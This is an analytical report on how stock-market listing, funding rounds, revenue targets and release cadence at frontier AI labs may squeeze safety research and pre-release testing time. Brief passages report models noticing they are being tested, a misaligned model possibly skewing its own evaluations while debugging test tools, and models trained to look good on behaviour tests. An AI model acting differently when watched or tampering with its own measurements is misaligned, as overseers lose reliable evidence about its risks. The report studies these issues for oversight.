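Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, thinks critics blame stock markets for far too much. Roe's *Missing the Target* (2022) looks at the economy as a whole. If impatient shareholders were doing serious damage, Roe argues, research spending by US companies should have shrunk, but it has grown faster than the economy for decades. Investment in plant and equipment has declined, but it has also declined in rich countries where the stock market has less power over companies. Like Jensen, Roe points to the high valuations of companies whose profits lay years ahead.

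Roe also argues that if a listed company drops a promising project out of short-termism, a start-up or a private owner can take it up. Studies of individual companies would then find real short-termism without the country losing much research.

Growth in total research spending doesn't show what companies would have spent under less pressure, and it can hide a move from slow projects to quick ones. A few giant companies could also account for most of the growth. Still, the economy-wide evidence makes it hard to believe that quarterly reports do severe damage everywhere. Graham and colleagues' survey and Kraft and colleagues' result are both consistent with a moderate effect.

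The argument that others will pick up dropped projects is much weaker for frontier labs, because some safety work won't get done unless the lab does it. A university or start-up can continue interpretability research on smaller models, but it can't examine a lab's unreleased model without the lab's permission or protect the lab's weights from theft.

Roe also thinks people often blame short horizons for harms that are really externalities, such as pollution. The investment studies are not evidence against that explanation, because they measure companies' losses and leave out harm to outsiders. Only Budish and colleagues try to estimate a loss to people outside the company.

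### The proposal to let companies report twice a year

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to make quarterly reports optional. A company could replace its three quarterly reports with one covering its first six months, and would still file an annual report. It would choose each year by ticking a box on the annual report, and would continue to report quarterly if it left the box blank (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*). According to Ho (2026), in *Chair Atkins*, the proposal responded to a recommendation President Trump made in September 2025 and was part of SEC chairman Paul Atkins's plan to attract more companies to the stock market.

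Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) sets out supporters' three main arguments for half-yearly reporting. The first is cost. The SEC estimates that a company would spend about $132,000 a year on the single half-yearly report, compared with about $330,000 on three quarterly ones. The second is that less frequent reports would ease the pressure for quick results, especially at companies that do a lot of research. The third is that each company knows best what its investors need. Atkins expressed this as "Let the market decide", and said that half-yearly reports had caused no significant problems in Britain, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Atkins* (2026). When the stock exchange operator Nasdaq surveyed 183 listed companies in 2019, 75% said that they or their investors would benefit from a half-yearly system.

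In its proposal, the SEC accepts that fewer reports could reduce the temptation to focus on short-term results, but says the change is "less likely to affect decision-making regarding long-horizon outcomes", such as investments meant to pay off in five or ten years. It adds that executives' pay and the forecasts companies give investors may matter more than the reporting schedule.

Investor groups fear they would lose information they use. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, warns in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that a company's results would become harder to compare over time. Small investors could suffer most, because large ones can buy other data, such as satellite images of shops' car parks. Insiders would also hold unpublished information for longer. According to *SEC's quarterly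 reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026), the Investment Adviser Association, whose members manage more than $57 trillion, rejects the idea that quarterly reports mainly serve short-term traders. It says long-term investors also have to watch a company's debts and management. It would prefer shorter quarterly reports, which would bring the United States closer to the system that had no visible effect on investment in Britain.

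By 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original letters to the SEC opposed the plan, according to a count by an Ohio State University professor in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. People who write to a regulator aren't a representative sample, and many used templates. Almazora also reports a survey of 2,500 analysts and portfolio managers, a better guide to professional opinion, in which 62% opposed the switch. Atkins replied that many letter writers had misunderstood a rule that would give companies a choice, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026).

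Both sides may be exaggerating how much the SEC's proposal would change. Companies usually announce their results in a press release before they file the formal quarterly report, and share prices react mainly to the release. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), written by accounting researchers who support the proposal, cites a study of more than 240,000 filings. About 80% of the quarterly reports in the study came out after such an announcement, and share prices barely moved when they did. The proposal would still allow quarterly press releases and calls with analysts. Brady and colleagues point out that foreign companies listed in the US often hold such calls voluntarily, and lenders often insist on quarterly figures. A company that kept the press release and dropped the report would save money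 on accountants and lawyers, but its managers would face much the same pressure every three months.

The accounting researchers conclude that companies can safely be allowed to choose whether to report quarterly. The same evidence suggests that this choice would do little to protect slow research. It is uncertain how many companies would stop reporting quarterly. Only 32% of the professionals in the survey expected companies to keep filing quarterly voluntarily, whereas in Britain 91% of the sample still reported quarterly two years after the rule ended. But the British statements were short and cheap to produce, so American companies would have more reason to stop.

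The SEC required some companies to report revenue every quarter from 1946, dropped that requirement in 1953, and then had 15 years of half-yearly reports before it adopted the present quarterly system in 1970. In 2018 it asked for views on reporting less often but took no action, as Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) recounts. When the SEC's 2026 proposal to make half-yearly reporting optional was under consideration in May, the commission had three Republican members and no Democrats, and Accounting Today's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Option Stirs Friction* (2026) described the plan as likely to pass. In September, Persson (2026) warned in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* that more options could make company reports less standardised. The SEC appears not to have adopted a final rule by early December 2026,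 so companies still had to report every quarter.

If the SEC adopts the proposal as written, newly listed companies could use their prospectus to choose half-yearly reporting. OpenAI might have that option if the rule took effect before its planned listing, while Anthropic would have to wait until an annual report to choose. The SEC has also asked whether to limit the choice to smaller companies. One possibility is to limit it to emerging growth companies, a category that excludes any company with yearly revenue of $1.235 billion or more and would therefore rule out both labs. Half-yearly reporting would save about $198,000 a year, a tiny amount for labs of their size.

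### What carries over to AI labs

Kraft and colleagues' estimate is probably the most useful one for AI labs. They found that companies that had to report more often cut their investment by roughly a sixth to a fifth. If a lab with 200 people on slow safety work responded in the same way, it would have 30 to 40 fewer people doing it. That would be a serious loss, but most of the work would continue. The true effect could be larger, because outsiders would notice cuts to a research programme less easily than cuts to a factory. It could also be much smaller, because safety teams cost little compared with data centres, and a lab that wants better quarterly profits can save far more elsewhere.

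Bernstein's result is harder to apply to AI labs. Patents are a reasonable record of what a chip or drug company has invented, but safety work earns few of them. Labs publish some of their interpretability research, which competitors can then use for free, and they have good reason to keep their security details secret. A patent count could therefore miss a collapse in safety research. Published papers, staff numbers and the share of computing power used for safety would be better measures, though labs seldom disclose the last. The finding about inventors may apply more easily, since a listing lets a lab's researchers sell their shares too.

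Founders also have more power at many AI companies than managers had in most of these studies. At Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, founders hold so many votes that impatient shareholders would find it very difficult to replace them. Google also refused to give analysts quarterly forecasts when it listed in 2004, citing its long-term goals. Bernstein found a smaller decline under chief executives who were hard to remove, which suggests that protecting founders from removal helps. But a founder with full voting control still has to care about the share price when the lab needs to sell more shares or pays its staff in them. A founder in a hurry can also use that control to ignore shareholders who would prefer more caution.

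The largest difference between these companies and a frontier lab is growth. Kraft and colleagues could detect a change worth less than 2% of assets because they studied many slow-growing companies. At a lab whose revenue grows as fast as OpenAI's, much larger changes would hide one of that size. The time scale is also a problem. Kraft and colleagues, like Bernstein, followed companies for about five years after the change they studied, and a frontier lab will have replaced its models many times by then.

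Budish and colleagues compared short and long projects within one field, so they didn't need a large number of similar companies. Their design may be the best one to copy because there are so few frontier AI labs. Researchers could choose safety projects of similar expected value inside a lab, some due to finish in six months and others in three years, and check which ones lose staff or computing power before a launch or a set of quarterly results. They would need the lab's internal records.

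## Funding rounds, revenue and model release dates

Outsiders can't see which projects lose staff before a deadline, but they can find out when the deadlines fall. Labs announce their funding rounds and new models, and their revenue figures come out in filings or leaks. Releases should cluster before funding rounds close or quarters end if financial deadlines determine their timing, and soon after rivals' releases if competition does.

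### Money from investors

Anthropic and OpenAI raised about $57 billion in their main funding rounds of 2025. In the first eleven months of 2026 they raised about $298 billion, including Anthropic's share sale.

| Date | Lab | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| 31 March 2025 | OpenAI | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion |
| 2 September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
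| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Late May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (share sale) | $81.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Still open in December 2026 | OpenAI | Seeking $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |

SoftBank, the Japanese company that led OpenAI's 2025 round, made part of its money conditional on a change of corporate form.

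The time between Anthropic's funding rounds fell from six months after the March 2025 round to five months, and then to three and a half. By the spring of 2026, the company was raising money almost as often as listed companies publish quarterly results.

Neither lab was about to run out of cash, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that OpenAI had about $130 billion and expected to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate the money would last nearly three years. If fundraising crowds out slow safety work mainly at labs that are short of cash, neither lab should have been under much pressure to cut that work in late 2026.

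Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, above its proposed range (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, according to CBS News, but closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). That gave the company a market value of $1.75 trillion. By 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price.

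Investors seem to value Anthropic largely by its sales. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the company's valuation in the May round at 20.5 times the $47 billion run-rate revenue it stated that month. The November offer price valued it at about 22 times its latest quarterly revenue, annualized. If investors kept to that multiple, a $1 billion shortfall in one quarter's revenue would lower the company's value by about $88 billion. Share prices don't follow a fixed multiple, but a sum of that size helps explain why managers would care about one quarter's sales.

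### Revenue and missed targets

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its prospectus on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) compares them with the earlier results. The January to March figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Operating profit or loss |
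|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Not stated | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages: it added $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second. The company blamed its loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented on expensive short-term contracts and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about another $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

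Mowshowitz thinks the slowdown came partly from weaker products. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's large commercial model, just as OpenAI's Astra was impressing people. Business may also be slow in the summer.

A few months later OpenAI had the same problem. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company's revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters and then stopped growing. OpenAI ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Forlini reports that growth stalled at least partly because customers had a poor opinion of the new GPT-6.2. These numbers come from leaks, and part of OpenAI's run rate is a projection of how much customers will use its products, so the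 run rate is less reliable than Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

OpenAI had missed targets before. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2026 that the company had fallen short of its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and had missed several monthly revenue targets early in 2026.

Both labs lost momentum when customers preferred a rival's model, so missing a revenue target and losing the lead can be nearly the same event. If managers then hurry, it is very hard to tell whether they are responding to investors or to competitors. The GPT-6.2 case also suggests that revenue pressure doesn't always push labs to release models faster, because a disappointing model can reduce sales even if it comes out on time.

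### Bills for computing power

Labs sign contracts for computing power years before they know how much they will sell. By early November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The payments probably won't be even, but if they were spread equally over the two decades that Rijo mentions, they would be about $45 billion a year. That is less than the $68 billion Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate.

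Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion of the total whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the three companies deliver the capacity, so if a data centre is delayed, the payments for it are too. Other contracts are easier to leave. For example, Anthropic rents computing power from its rival SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

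Anthropic's customers have committed to much less, only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of the end of June. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, to pay for its own commitments, but it also told investors there to expect slower growth over time.

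A fixed bill creates a revenue deadline even if nobody outside the company sees its accounts. Suppose a lab owes $5 billion a quarter for computing power and has half of its revenue left after other costs. It needs $10 billion of revenue a quarter to cover the bill. If it takes in $9 billion, it has to find $500 million from its savings or new investors every quarter until sales recover. If the contract doubles both the capacity and the bill in two years, the lab has two years to double its revenue.

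OpenAI faced this kind of deadline without a stock market listing. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The *Journal* reported in April that Friar had told colleagues she was worried about paying for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. She and Altman publicly denied any disagreement about buying more computing power. Google builds many of its own data centres and can pay for them out of advertising profits, so it could still pay its bills after a bad quarter for Gemini, its family of AI models.

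Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than its spending on computing and infrastructure. That spending was about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

A revenue shortfall might threaten safety researchers' jobs while making it easier for those who remained to get computing power. When capacity is scarce, a chip running an interpretability experiment can't serve a paying customer, and the $5 billion Anthropic spent on short-term computing suggests that its capacity was very scarce in the third quarter. If sales fell short, the lab would have idle chips that it had to pay for anyway, so experiments on them would cost little extra, but cash for salaries would be scarcer than computing power.

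### How often the labs release models

The table lists the main general-purpose models that the three labs released in 2025. It leaves out models that anyone can download, versions built for a single purpose and minor variants. If a lab released several models in the same week, the table counts them as one launch.

| Lab | Main launches in 2025 | Days between launches | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
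| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Claude 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Haiku 4.5 (15 Oct), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | 87, 75, 55, 16, 40 | 55 days |
| OpenAI | o3-mini (31 Jan), GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), GPT-4.1 and o3 (14 and 16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | 27, 46, 115, 97, 29 | 46 days |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), 2.5 Flash (17 Apr), 3 Pro (18 Nov), 3 Flash (17 Dec) | 48, 23, 215, 29 | 38.5 days |

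These medians are sensitive to which releases count as launches. OpenAI also released o3-pro, a more expensive version of o3, on 10 June 2025. Counting it as a launch splits the 115-day gap in two and raises OpenAI's median from 46 days to 51.5, even though it adds a launch.

Google released models much faster in the autumn of 2026. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), with an average of about 16 days between launches. Neon replaced Gemini 4 Argon in Google's consumer app (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026), where Argon had lasted less than two months.

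Some of these releases were small improvements. Neon scored one point higher on Artificial Analysis' main index than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17% less per task. Release dates also became harder to determine in 2026, because labs sometimes gave selected users a model before its general release, as Google did with Carbon. A median for 2026 would depend heavily on which of the two dates was used.

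The pace of launches matters more for slow safety work than the exact median. At Anthropic's 2025 rate, a team that starts a two-year study of the newest model would see about 13 launches before it finishes, and at Google's autumn 2026 rate it would see about 45.

### What the releases line up with

Four of the 17 launches in 2025 fell in the last month of a quarter, compared with about six expected by chance. This is only weak evidence against quarterly deadlines. A model released on 29 September adds almost nothing to third-quarter revenue, so a lab that wanted to raise a quarter's revenue might release early in the quarter instead.

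Model releases line up more closely with funding rounds. Anthropic and OpenAI closed five main rounds between January 2025 and March 2026, and four of them closed within 30 days after the lab released a new model. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week before closing its March 2025 round and Claude Opus 4.6 a week before closing its February 2026 round. The exception was OpenAI's March 2025 round, which closed 32 days after a release.

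That may still be luck. The labs release models so often that about 45% of days in 2025 fell within 30 days after a lab's own launch. At that rate, at least four matches out of five would occur by chance about one time in eight. Labs also choose when to close a round. Investors usually negotiate for weeks beforehand, and a company may prefer to announce the funding while a new model is getting good reviews. In that case the launch would influence the date of the round, and researchers would lose no time as a result.

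There is no sign in the dates that the labs follow each other. Seven of the 17 launches came within two weeks after a launch by one of the other two labs, compared with about six expected by chance. Four of Google's five launches came that soon after a rival's, compared with two expected by chance, but among three labs, one could easily look unusual by chance alone.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many tests. In response, Altman sent OpenAI staff a memo on 1 December declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, *The Information* and *The Wall Street Journal* reported. He moved staff onto the effort and delayed other products, including advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

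The memo is much better evidence about motives than any pattern of dates. Advertising was one of OpenAI's most obvious new sources of income, and Altman delayed it to keep users from leaving for a rival. A company that cared mainly about the next few months' revenue might have done the opposite. The memo shows that competition can make OpenAI postpone other plans, but it doesn't show that safety research was postponed, since the delayed projects that reporters listed were all products.

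It is unclear whether the code red determined when GPT-5.2 came out. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the extra people had helped but were not the reason for releasing the model that week. Training a model takes months, so a memo sent ten days before a launch can change only the last stage of the work, which includes some of the testing.

GPT-5.2 appeared 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro and 17 days after Claude Opus 4.5, so the two-week test misses this case. A four-week window would include it, but for OpenAI that window would cover about two thirds of 2025, and almost any launch would count as a reaction to another lab's release.

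The three labs can also react to releases from other labs. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini within days, although it had already announced a release around that time. A lab can also react to a launch it only expects. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The release dates cannot show whether either company was trying to get ahead of the other.

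### Listed and private labs

Release dates from 2025 give mixed evidence on whether quarterly reporting makes labs release models more often. Google, which reported quarterly while Anthropic and OpenAI were private, had the shortest median gap between releases of the three. But it also had the longest single gap, 215 days between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and launched the fewest main models.

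Google went seven months without a main launch in 2025, then released four models in seven weeks in 2026. Alphabet reported every quarter throughout, so something other than quarterly reporting must explain the change. Rivals had become stronger, and AI tools were speeding up the work. Huamani reported that an outside evaluation found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If Google has had similar help, it could release models faster without taking anyone off slow research.

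Google and OpenAI have responded to a rival's success in much the same way despite their different owners. Google declared a "code red" in December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI declared one three years later, though it didn't have to publish any results. Quarterly reporting could still make Google more sensitive to a rival than a private company would be, because its investors learn within three months if it loses ground.

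Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese labs with a slower reporting schedule, listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. The exchange requires half-yearly reports, and quarterly ones are voluntary. Each company released a new model 17 days before its listing (Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and MiniMax's M2.1) and another in mid-February. At each lab, the two releases were about seven weeks apart, close to OpenAI's median gap between releases in 2025.

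That is some evidence that labs can keep up such a pace without quarterly reports. The launches just before the listings also fit the pattern at Anthropic and OpenAI, which tend to release a new model shortly before they raise money. But the two Chinese companies compete in the same market and listed a day apart, so they are closer to one example than to two.

Collecting enough launches to detect an effect of quarterly reporting would take years. Suppose reporting raised the share of a lab's launches that fall in the last month of a quarter from a third to a half, which would be a large effect. A researcher would need about 50 launches to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and a lab with six launches a year would take more than eight years to produce them. Anthropic's first full quarter as a listed company starts in January 2027, so for years a comparison of its launches before and after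 the listing will rely on only a few dates.

Release dates also measure only how fast a lab brings its work to market. A lab could release a model every two weeks without disrupting a well-funded interpretability team, or release one a year and have no such team. A launch date more directly affects the people who have to test the model before release.

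## Time for testing before and after release

Some tests take an afternoon and others take most of a year, so how much a fixed launch date harms testing depends on which tests have to fit into the time left.

Labs publish the results of their pre-release evaluations in a model card or system card, which is supposed to appear with the model.

### The steps of an evaluation

Testers first decide which threats to look for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates research, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Each threat needs a threshold that a test could detect. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if Anthropic could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation plausibly explains much of the change.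 These definitions are hard to get right, and the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two thresholds since the previous edition. But a lab can reuse a definition for later models, so this step rarely delays a launch.

Building the tasks takes longer. A good task needs instructions, a safe computer environment and a scoring rule, and testers usually want to know how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a set of 189 software tasks in 2025, and skilled people spent more than 1,500 hours attempting them to provide these times. This work grows as models improve, because harder tasks take people longer. Suppose a lab wants 40 tasks that each take an expert a week, and has three experts try each one. Those attempts take 120 weeks of expert work, so a team of twelve would need ten weeks to finish them before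 the lab tests a model.

Next, testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. They give the model tools, reword instructions, allow more attempts and sometimes train it further on the task. This can take days or weeks, and testers must repeat much of it for each new model. A hurried attempt can make a dangerous model look safe, and the score doesn't show how much ability the testers missed.

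Some questions need human trials, which measure whether people do better with the model than without it. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus. Some could use AI models, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core steps, a difference that chance could easily explain. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic alone had released at least four more models since the trial ended.

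Anthropic's executives approve a risk assessment before outside reviewers comment on it. Experts draft the assessment, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. When the company uses its full external review process, outside reviewers receive the assessment within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's, but the outside review would still come after the executives' approval.

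### Why the tests take longer than a release cycle

Anthropic described this problem when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its quick tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

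Slow trials can confirm a danger in the newest model, but they can hardly rule one out, because the model they test is an older one. If the older model gave novices a lot of help with a weapon, its successor probably does too, but the successor might give such help even if the older model gave none.

Labs' existing tests also become too easy for new models. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic had the same difficulty in February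 with Claude Opus 4.6, which had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests for AI research, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

Tests that look inside a model can also take too long to finish before release. In *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of finished and abandoned safety targets, Anthropic warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished before the model's first release. By October, the company could report that all its recent system cards included some interpretability evidence, so at least some of the work was done in time. It is unknown how much more the company would have found with another month.

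For some risks, extra weeks of testing before a launch would do little good. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Labs report scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. Developing a reliable measure is a research problem that could take years.

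The mismatch claim is therefore stronger for building tests than for running them. A lab without excellent tests could still be unsure after delaying a launch by two months, whereas a lab that has them might learn most of what it needs in two weeks.

### How long testers have had

The reports that made testing time controversial concern OpenAI in 2024 and early 2025. The testing times they describe are usually compared with that of GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. OpenAI said it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023.

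In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Employees were invited to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. An unnamed member of the team responsible for catastrophic risks told the paper that a week was enough to complete the tests but wasn't the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for staff. According to the GPT-4o system card, published that August, outside experts had been trying to provoke harmful behaviour from early versions since March, so the week covered only the last and most formal tests.

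The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. Some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, a reasoning model due out within days.

Other testers had more time. METR said it had about three weeks with o3. It had one week with GPT-4.5 that February and about four weeks with GPT-5 in the summer.

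Only a few exact testing periods are public for 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the release. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days (METR, 2026).

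| Model | Release | Who tested it | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI and outside experts | More than 6 months, including safety improvements |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's risk team | About 1 week for final tests |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 1 week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some other testers | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | About 4 weeks |
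| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days from first access to release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Testing windows have become much shorter since GPT-4. Since early 2025 they have mostly ranged from one to four weeks, with no clear trend. The table mixes labs and kinds of testing, so it doesn't support stronger conclusions.

The number of days outsiders get for testing is also becoming a poorer measure of how much they learn. METR based its view of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and used its own tests as a supplement. This saves time, but METR depends on the company for most of its evidence. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

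A shorter window can be reasonable for many recent releases, which are small upgrades to models that testers already know, whereas GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor. But several small upgrades, each checked only briefly, can add up to a large change that nobody has studied at length.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The company was private, so competition is a better explanation than quarterly reporting for its hurry to release the model. No public record shows how its leaders chose the launch date.

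### Late and missing model cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published a short one about three weeks later, and critics complained that it had little detail on safety. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report on each significant new model. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

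OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because the company didn't consider it a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

When a card is late, outsiders can't tell during the first weeks of customer adoption whether the lab tested the model carefully, though the tests themselves may have been done on time. In Stein's model, managers are most tempted to cut what investors can't see. But only Google's parent company was listed at the time, so the lapses don't suggest that quarterly reporting in particular was the cause.

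### Automation and testing after release

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few days later OpenAI revised its safety framework and described a growing set of automated tests, meant to keep pace with more frequent model improvements, alongside slower investigations by experts.

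The best evidence for this reply comes from the jailbreak-finding system that Anthropic finished in October. The company compared the system's attacks with those that paid outsiders had made between April and September 2026, using eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of filter, for 24 comparisons in total. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders' contests had lasted weeks to months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but the gap is so large that the system would still be much faster even if the results were considerably overstated.

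Jailbreak testing suits automation because each attempt either gets past the filter or doesn't, and a machine can keep trying overnight. Tests in which novices learn laboratory technique are harder to speed up, because software can't make the novices learn faster. Automation also creates a problem when the model being tested does some of the work. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Opus 4.6 that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the tools for evaluating it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such an opportunity to influence the measurements.

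Testing can also continue after launch. OpenAI's outside experts kept testing GPT-4o until late June 2024, about six weeks after its release, and Anthropic ran its jailbreak contests on filters already in use. If a lab finds that customers can misuse a model, it can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but it can't undo harm already done or recall stolen weights.

Testing around a public launch also misses what a model does inside the lab beforehand. Anthropic's rules allow staff to start using a new model before its audit is complete, and the company says the officer in charge "usually will" permit this, as long as the audit follows within a reasonable time. A lab that uses a model to write code or run research is exposed to some of its risks before the launch.

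### Safety reports on their own schedule

For that reason, some testers want to assess whole companies at regular intervals. METR (2026) calls this a much more promising way to examine misalignment than studying one model at its release. It tried the approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that the four companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. The report came out in May, two months after the period ended.

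Anthropic had published its own trial risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. The report looked at the models the company had in use that summer and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

Anthropic's policy now requires a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not a launch is due. The report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every public model, and internal models that pose much greater risks than those in earlier reports. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

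California and the European Union have added schedules too. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and places the most requirements on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. In the EU, companies can voluntarily follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Source of the duty | What the lab provides | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
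| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report | Every three to six months | The public, with redactions |
| SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | "Every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Transparency report on a new model | By the time of its release | The public |
| EU code | Report on a model's risks and safeguards | By the time of its release, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office |

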